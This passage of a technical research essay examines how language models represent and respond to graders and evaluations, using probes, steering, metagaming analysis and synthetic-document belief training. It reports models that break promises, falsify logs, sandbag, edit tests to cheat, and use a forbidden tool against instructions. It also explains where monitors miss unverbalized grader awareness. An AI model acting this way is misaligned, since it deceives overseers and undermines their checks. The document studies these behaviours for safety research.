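In the Mythos 5 study, both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind appeared almost only there. Most of the awareness was nominal. Because NLAs can confabulate, Anthropic also compared the activations on the same tokens with its contrast-pair vectors. The activations resembled these vectors more closely in high-risk environments than in low-risk ones. Within the high-risk group, the resemblance was closer in episodes that the NLA method had flagged.

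The agreement between the two methods makes pure confabulation less likely. But both used the same activations, so code or instructions that mention tests and scores could have raised both measures.

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of learned features, failed to measure grader awareness. Anthropic suggests that its autoencoders may lack the relevant features, or that its procedure for interpreting features may be inadequate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a similar problem with a model they knew exploited its reward model's biases. They found sparse autoencoder features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that these were reward-model biases.

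Grader awareness rose during training in the high-risk environments. Both kinds of NLA measurement increased, and the nominal kind increased more. A separate monitor read only the model's written reasoning and looked for references to guidelines or instructions that weren't in the task. It also flagged more episodes as training went on, though far fewer than the NLA method did.

### Steering against the grader

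To test whether the representation affected behavior, Anthropic steered the model away from grader awareness in a random sample of the high-risk environments. The researchers used three contrast-pair vectors, applied them at every layer, and kept the strength low enough that output quality barely changed. They also made a control vector from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

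They measured three habits in how the model presented its work:

- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

Steering made these habits less frequent and lowered the model's behavioral reward, which a model-based grader assigns. The vector aimed most specifically at exploiting a judge lowered this reward the most. This is the best evidence so far that a frontier model's representation of its grader contributes to behavior the grader rewards.

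The effects of steering were mainly stylistic. It had little apparent influence on the content or implementation of the solutions, although Anthropic didn't measure either. It also didn't cause any egregious increase in misaligned behavior. The researchers didn't run the opposite experiment, which would steer toward grader awareness and look for more exploitation. They caution that the version they studied differed from the final Mythos 5 in ways that could significantly change the results.

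A vector about trains is a weak control because it shows only the effect of an unrelated disturbance. A stronger control, like the style vector for the folder agent, would come from a coding prompt that mentions something irrelevant to grading, such as the programming language.

Grader awareness was not the only cause of the habits; other features of the training prompts must have encouraged them too. Using the NLA method, the researchers found little grader awareness in transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of the model. They then made training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's messages and adding parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The habits became less frequent and the training reward fell, but grader awareness declined only modestly.

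### Whether there is a grader, and which one

If the folder agent is a language model that knows someone will score its work, it might represent that fact equally strongly under Maria and Tom. The grader-awareness vector would then give high readings with both overseers and wouldn't help tell them apart. The agent could also track how often Maria objects without representing her as a grader.

Højmark and colleagues cite linear probes on Claude Fable 5 as evidence that the model represents more and less hackable environments differently. But the environments differed in their prompts and objectives as well as their graders, so a probe could distinguish them using information about the task alone.

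A better test could use two of Anthropic's prompts. One adds that a grader will score the code's correctness, and the other that it will score the style. Subtracting one prompt's vector from the other's cancels the shared starting prompt and leaves a candidate direction for what the grader rewards. An experimenter could give a model identical coding tasks under two graders, one rewarding correctness and the other style, and reveal the difference only through comments on earlier work. Readings along this direction should be the same before the first comment. If they diverge as comments accumulate, even for graders with unfamiliar wording, the model is probably estimating the grader's reward function.

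### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, again reports unverbalized grader awareness. In one example from internal use, a near-final version of the model fetched a web page with a command-line tool despite an explicit instruction not to use such tools for this purpose. NLA descriptions suggested that it was considering how a grader would see the action, although this was not a training episode and no reward was at stake. This is a single transcript, but it suggests that a model can carry the idea of a grader into ordinary use.

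The researchers also found that Opus 5 was less likely than three other recent Claude models to mention being tested, but they could not identify why. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, during training, the model mentioned graders more often in agentic coding environments than in alignment environments. On matched coding tasks, it mentioned them about as often as Opus 5 did.

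### Probes that read the look of a test

Many studies use similar methods to look for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Test prompts tend to look different from users' messages, and a probe may detect only that difference. The same confound could affect probes for graders.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama 3.3 70B. The probe they used in most of their experiments separated test transcripts from deployment transcripts with an AUROC of 0.816. A classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584, one that counted special characters scored 0.598, and a random direction scored 0.517. The probe's score is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same dataset.

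These baselines rule out only simple cues. The researchers examined individual prompts and found that those with test-like readings often had more structured formatting. Some math questions from real users also got test-like readings because they resembled benchmark questions.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design to separate context from format. Researchers usually train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user prompts. Devbunova added user prompts rewritten as benchmark questions, and casual test prompts taken from the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark. The table gives the share of each set that the probes classified as tests, based on activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

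| Training data for the probe | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | Casual user prompts | User prompts in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and casual user prompts only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe made the errors a format detector would make. Prompt length couldn't explain its success, because Devbunova had matched the lengths in its training data. Tone couldn't explain it either, because the probe still classified almost all user prompts as ordinary use after they were rewritten in an academic style without the benchmark structure.

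The second probe relies less on format, but it may not detect evaluation itself. Both sets of user prompts came from the same collection of conversations, so the probe could have learned to recognize the topics in that collection. A stronger test would use user prompts and benchmarks from sources not used to fit the probe. The folder experiment guards against the same problem by crossing strictness with style and task.

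A second weakness of these studies is that they label each prompt by its source, not by whether the model recognized it as a test. Donnelly and colleagues built their model with the section sign to supply the missing label. Whether the sign appeared depended on what the model believed about its situation. When the system prompt said that the interaction was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in less than 1% of answers.

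The researchers tested ten linear probes, the Jacobian Lens and an activation oracle. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation will make more likely later on, and the oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. Across four sets of prompts, the median AUROC was 0.66 for the best probe, 0.72 for the best version of the Jacobian Lens and 0.63 for the best version of the oracle. A contrast-pair vector from earlier work, built from statements that the model was talking to either a real user or an evaluator, had a median of 0.49.

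That contrast-pair vector scored 0.93 on one set, a benchmark of reasoning problems. But every prompt in that set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the opening word predicted the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. A method could therefore do well on this set without detecting any belief about evaluation.

The experiment's design may explain part of the poor performance. The researchers built all the detectors on the original model, and the training that added the section sign may have changed how the model represents tests. The sign also covered only some kinds of recognition. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model remarked on a test-like question (rank correlation 0.42), but not on prompts where that model remarked on the intent behind a request (−0.09).

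Montoya, Haskins and Adams had more success in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference. They used models trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in contexts that looked like evaluations. They then resampled parts of the models' reasoning until their checks detected no mention of being evaluated.

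The main model, from the Nemotron family, still used type hints more often in evaluation contexts, by 7.0 percentage points. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the gap was 65.3 points. Linear probes fitted only on non-coding examples could tell the two contexts apart using the models' responses, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71. The behavior therefore didn't depend on the model putting its awareness into words.

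The two studies may disagree because their models relied on different cues. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Montoya and colleagues' set-up follows an earlier one in which the model learned to treat a fictional evaluation company as a sign of a test. Donnelly and colleagues' model had to infer from the question that it was being tested. A vector built from explicit statements about evaluation may detect an explicit cue better than an inference. If so, contrast pairs would be less reliable when the model has to work out an overseer's strictness from remarks than when the prompt states it.

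### What models write about their graders

Written reasoning is easier to read than activations, and it sometimes includes explicit mentions of the grader. In a March 2026 study, OpenAI used the term metagaming for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. For example, a model asked to fix some code may reason about whether hidden tests will catch a shortcut. Reasoning can count as metagaming even if it doesn't settle whether the model is in training, testing or deployment, and even if it is wrong about what earns reward.

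The researchers examined checkpoints from part of the reinforcement learning that produced the model o3, before any safety training. Metagaming increased in tests of both alignment and capabilities. The share of samples in which the model said that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capabilities tests. A search limited to such statements would have missed the increase in metagaming on capabilities tests. In one environment, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

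Incentives did affect how much the model reasoned about its evaluation. In one environment, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training in this environment, but not in a variant where scoring below the threshold would block deployment. This fits the earlier expectation that a model will pay more attention to its overseer when doing so could change its best action, although the study measured what the model wrote rather than an internal estimate.

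During training, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" also became more frequent and increasingly referred to oversight outside the scenario. The researchers noticed this only through extensive manual review. A keyword search would probably have missed it, and a contrast pair built around the word "grader" might also miss a concept the model had come to express in other words.

A fall in stated metagaming is hard to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in this training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In another test, where the model could deliberately underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from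 1.7% to 10.8%.

Other evidence shows that models can tailor their actions to a grader without mentioning it. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two checkpoints related to o3 wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without any writing about graders. They also cite an activation monitor that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

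Models can become more aware of evaluations while mentioning them less often. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the share it mentioned spontaneously fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. However, asking afterward may prompt the model to notice clues it had previously ignored.

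OpenAI is using models' current statements to check other detection methods while the reasoning is still readable. For the folder agent, an experimenter could collect episodes in which the model writes that Maria will probably object, and test whether a strictness probe already indicated high strictness before that statement. Tokens from the statement would be unsuitable because the probe could just be detecting the words.

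Even a good match in those episodes wouldn't guarantee that the probe works when the model is silent. Heidari and colleagues compared probe readings with stated evaluation awareness in six models. The rank correlation was below 0.19 at every layer and mostly no better than for random directions. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no stated awareness, so there was little variation for the probe to match. Yet adding the probe's direction to the activations made the models mention evaluation more often.

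## Changing what a language model believes its grader wants

In contrastive belief training, the experimenter trains a model further to change what it believes its grader rewards, then checks whether its behavior changes accordingly. Unlike steering, this method doesn't need a direction in the activations, which a probe or contrast pair may identify incorrectly. Højmark and colleagues developed it to measure reward-seeking, which they define as how strongly a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader's preferences.

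### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The method relies on synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and transcripts that treat an invented fact as true. The experimenter then trains the model under study to predict their text. Anthropic used such documents to teach Llama 3.3 70B about 52 biases of reward models.

Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on matched sets of documents. In one set, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer explicit loops. The other set reverses these preferences. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about each of two authorities (parties whose preferences might guide the model). The four authorities used in the study were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European Union law. The documents described only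 what the authorities reward, never how AI models behave, so that a copy couldn't imitate behavior it had read about.

The researchers also tried stating the preferences in the prompt, which takes less work. Both an early and a late checkpoint from OpenAI's o3 training run shifted toward the grader's stated preference, but the shift wasn't consistently larger in the late one. GPT-5.5 shifted 19 and 40 percentage points toward the grader's preference when the user's message stated the conflict, but slightly away from it when the researchers added one line hinting at a hidden purpose. A model may recognize a stated conflict as a test and choose what it thinks the tester wants to see.

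### The log-odds gap

Let $f$ be a behavior, such as writing comprehensions. One copy learns that the grader prefers $f$ and the other authority prefers its opposite, and $r_1$ is how often $f$ appears in that copy's outputs. The second copy learns the reverse, and $r_2$ is how often $f$ appears in its outputs. The measure is

$$\text{gap}=\operatorname{logit}r_1-\operatorname{logit}r_2,\qquad \operatorname{logit}r=\log\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

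A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds make behaviors with different starting rates easier to compare, because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. The researchers calculate the rate for $k$ occurrences in $n$ samples as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to avoid infinite log-odds.

They also applied the method to honesty. In a coding task, the model needed a restricted tool, but a supervisor would grant access only if the model promised never to use it. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

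| | Early o3 checkpoint | Late o3 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the promise, grader believed to reward task completion | 40% | 87% |
| Broke the promise, grader believed to reward honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference in percentage points | 16 | 78 |
| Log-odds gap | 0.75 | 4.21 |

For the late checkpoint, the gap is $\log(0.87/0.13)-\log(0.09/0.91)=1.90+2.31=4.21$. Reversing the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint. With about 300 samples per condition, the correction for infinite values barely changes these figures. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small early in training and large late in training.

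Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that any document about honesty made the model more honest. Comparing the two copies with each other, instead of with the original model, removes much of that shared effect.

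### Belief transfer

The researchers first tried changing one belief at a time. They took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about a European law requiring list comprehensions. The model reasoned that leadership must want to comply with the law, and wrote list comprehensions. Its behavior shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents named, so the researchers couldn't use the shift to identify which authority the model had learned to please.

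The researchers call this belief transfer. It could also make a helpful model look like a reward-seeker if the model infers that users want whatever the grader rewards. The shorter *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) adds that the documents might simply make comprehensions more salient.

In a simple model of the contrast, the grader's preference moves the log-odds of $f$ by $g$ in the direction the grader prefers, and the other authority's preference moves them by $d$ in its own direction. If the log-odds would otherwise be $b$, they are $b+g-d$ in the copy where the grader favors $f$ and the other authority opposes it, and $b-g+d$ in the copy where the preferences are reversed. The gap between them is $2(g-d)$, so $b$ cancels, as does any extra attention that both sets of documents draw to $f$. A model that responds only to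 users' preferences has $g=0$ and a negative gap. The documents state what users want, so the model no longer has to infer it from what the grader wants. A gap of zero is ambiguous, since the model may weigh both authorities equally or ignore both.

Training an agent on claims about an overseer can also change its other beliefs. If an experimenter trains the folder agent on documents saying that Maria penalizes deletions, the agent may conclude that the files are valuable. It would then ask before deleting them under Tom as well, and its caution with Maria might have nothing to do with her scoring. To control for this, the experimenter can train one copy of the agent on documents saying that Maria penalizes deletions and Tom rewards them, and another copy on documents saying the reverse, so that the files seem about equally valuable to both copies.

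### Models trained to please one authority

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version's gaps favored the authority it was trained to please. For comprehensions, the grader-pleasing version's gap favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points.

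On three other coding evaluations, the user-pleasing version sided slightly with the grader. The researchers give a plausible explanation based on its training, which is that the original model already leaned toward the grader and this version had learned its role least well. Training still moved the gap toward users on all four evaluations. The result shows that a single gap can indicate the wrong authority, so comparing gaps before and after training is safer.

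Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models for a more independent test. Both had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests that checked their work. Højmark and colleagues measured the gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the grader's three opponents. The gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version, compared with 2 and 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately reported that the training seemed to affect gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The documents never mentioned the models' methods of cheating, so the training appears to have made the models more responsive to the grader in general.

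For the o3 run, the researchers trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest for every pair that included the grader, with a posterior probability of 1.000. The gap changed less for pairs without the grader. But on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 0.17. All four checkpoints came from a single training run, before any safety training.

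### Implanted beliefs that models don't recall

Most of the evaluations used short, fairly simple programming tasks. Models may find it harder to use implanted beliefs in longer, more complex tasks. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes models that could state an implanted fact when asked but didn't apply it to a task. Recall improved when the training data excluded ordinary web text and the documents were closer to the test setting. On the promise-keeping task, Kimi K2.5 mentioned its implanted beliefs about error handling in only about 1% of samples, so a small gap there may reflect poor recall rather than indifference to the grader.

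Models also recall some authorities' preferences better than others. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please leadership correctly reported the European law's preference only 27% of the time after training on contrasting documents. Repeating the training without the documents about leadership raised recall to 100%. The model could learn the fact, but a competing preference interfered with its answers.

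Uneven recall weakens the protection against belief transfer. In their written reasoning on four of the coding evaluations, the o3 checkpoints almost never mentioned any authority's implanted preference except the grader's. A model that recalls only the grader's preference faces no conflict and could still assume that users share it. The gap still grew when the researchers kept only samples in which the model correctly recalled the implanted preferences, but recalling one authority's preference was enough to qualify. On each of the ten evaluations added to the original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples. Models may use a belief without writing it down, so their written reasoning doesn't establish how often they considered both authorities.

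Differences between the documents could also favor one authority. The researchers matched the documents' number, total length, tone and structure, but a claim about a grader's taste in quotation marks may still be more believable than the same claim about a company's leadership. A fixed difference of this kind can't explain why the gap grew between checkpoints that trained on the same documents, but the gap could have grown if later checkpoints found the claims about graders increasingly plausible. The late checkpoint gave slightly lower realism ratings to the documents for all four authorities, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

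Fine-tuning can have side effects too. Højmark and Scheurer report that 2% to 10% of gpt-oss-120b's responses trailed off into gibberish. They also found lower scores on tests of instruction-following and knowledge. The method assumes that these side effects are the same in both copies.

Even a belief that passes many tests may not have the expected effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) as acceptable because it helps developers find those flaws. The model endorsed this view in direct questions, related tasks and debates. They then trained it to reward hack, to see whether the belief would prevent the broader misalignment that often follows. Misalignment scores were higher with the documents (0.37 to 0.55 across four runs) than without them (0.25 to 0.36 across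 five runs). Using a prompt during training that described hacking as acceptable did prevent the misalignment. Documents also worked as intended when they linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, a connection the model didn't already have. Højmark and colleagues didn't test the effects of later training, but these results are a reason not to treat correct answers about a belief as proof that it guides behavior.

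### Readers' objections

In an online discussion of the reward-seeking study, a reader asked whether the method works only because developers haven't yet trained models to distrust such documents. One of the researchers replied that more capable models might notice the false information, and that even current models could probably learn to. The researchers had searched about 80,000 samples for written doubts and found one in which a model considered that the implanted information might be fake, though this search would miss any doubts a model didn't write down.

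Another reader objected that the study measured behavior without looking inside the models, and proposed searching for features related to graders and testing whether removing them changes the result. This is a fair criticism of any claim about mechanism, but the behavioral gap doesn't depend on finding such a feature. The same reader thought a leadership policy on loops or quotation marks might be too odd to matter much. The honesty experiment partly answers that objection, since honesty is a much more natural thing for a company's leadership to demand.

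### Two named overseers

The experimenter could adapt the method to a folder agent built on a language model, using two overseers the agent has never met, Vera and Hugo. Jose and Stastny's results favor new names, because the documents then don't have to override anything the agent has learned about them. But the agent may find new names harder to recall than a familiar concept such as a grader.

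1. **Finish randomized-overseer training first.** Later training could change the effect of an implanted belief in unexpected ways.

2. **Write the documents.** For copy A, Vera rewards asking before every deletion and Hugo rewards freeing space without interruptions. For copy B, they swap preferences. The documents should describe folder jobs like those in the test, but not how an agent behaves. Names need checking, because Højmark and Scheurer once found 439,000 occurrences of "Sarah Chen" in their generated documents.

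3. **Test recall.** Ask each copy what both overseers reward, and check whether it uses the information on a few practice jobs.

4. **Run the same jobs under both overseers.** Vera or Hugo signs an otherwise identical opening message. The agent then chooses whether to delete a folder's contents without asking, before any remark reveals what the overseer actually rewards.

Højmark and colleagues kept the situation the same and changed only the beliefs. Here the overseer changes too, so the experimenter can test whether the agent applies each belief to the right person. If $R_A(\text{Hugo})$ is how often copy A deletes without asking under Hugo, the overseer gap is

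$$\big[\operatorname{logit}R_A(\text{Hugo})-\operatorname{logit}R_A(\text{Vera})\big]-\big[\operatorname{logit}R_B(\text{Hugo})-\operatorname{logit}R_B(\text{Vera})\big].$$

The table gives invented deletion rates for four kinds of agent.

| Agent's behavior | A, Vera | A, Hugo | B, Vera | B, Hugo | Overseer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its belief about the overseer present | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 5.55 |
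| Treats every overseer alike | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Applies Vera's preference to everyone | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Is bolder with Hugo whatever it has read | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0 |

The third agent shows belief transfer because it treats Vera's preference as a fact about the job. Someone who tested it only under Vera would mistake it for the first agent.

The experimenter should repeat the procedure on the language model from just before randomized-overseer training. Many models would try to accommodate a named person's wishes without this training, so only a larger gap after it would suggest that the training made the agent rely more on its beliefs about overseers. Even then, the agent might be trying to help Vera rather than earn her reward. To separate these motives, the experimenter could train another pair of copies on documents in which Vera's wishes conflict with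 how she scores the work.

The agent can identify a named overseer immediately, so this design can't show that it infers anything from remarks. Another version could leave the overseers unnamed. In copy A's documents, overseers who object often reward freed disk space, and those who rarely object reward tidy file names. Copy B's documents reverse this. The experimenter would replay five routine steps with different numbers of objections, then offer a choice between freeing space and tidying names. As objections increase, an agent that acts on the remarks should choose to free space more often in copy A and less often in copy B. Holding the fifth remark fixed would show whether the earlier ones matter. A null result would be only weak evidence that the agent keeps no estimate of the overseer, because it could infer the overseer's type but fail to recall the implanted rule. Stating the type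 in the prompt would show whether the agent can apply the rule when it doesn't have to infer the type.

### Use without a location

A large overseer gap would be evidence that the agent uses beliefs about what each overseer rewards to choose its actions. The test wouldn't require a probe or edits to activations, so the result wouldn't depend on choosing the right direction or layer.

The gap wouldn't show where the agent holds its estimate of the current overseer. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, and the same behavior could come from information in one layer or many. The agent could also reread Vera's name at each decision and recall what she rewards, without holding an estimate in between.

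Probes could help narrow this down. In the named version, a probe for how strongly the overseer penalizes unapproved deletions should read higher under Vera in copy A than in copy B. The experimenter could then erase the information the probe detects and measure the overseer gap again. If the gap shrank while the agent still managed its folders competently, the erased information probably contributed to the choice. An unchanged gap would be as ambiguous as any other null result from erasure.
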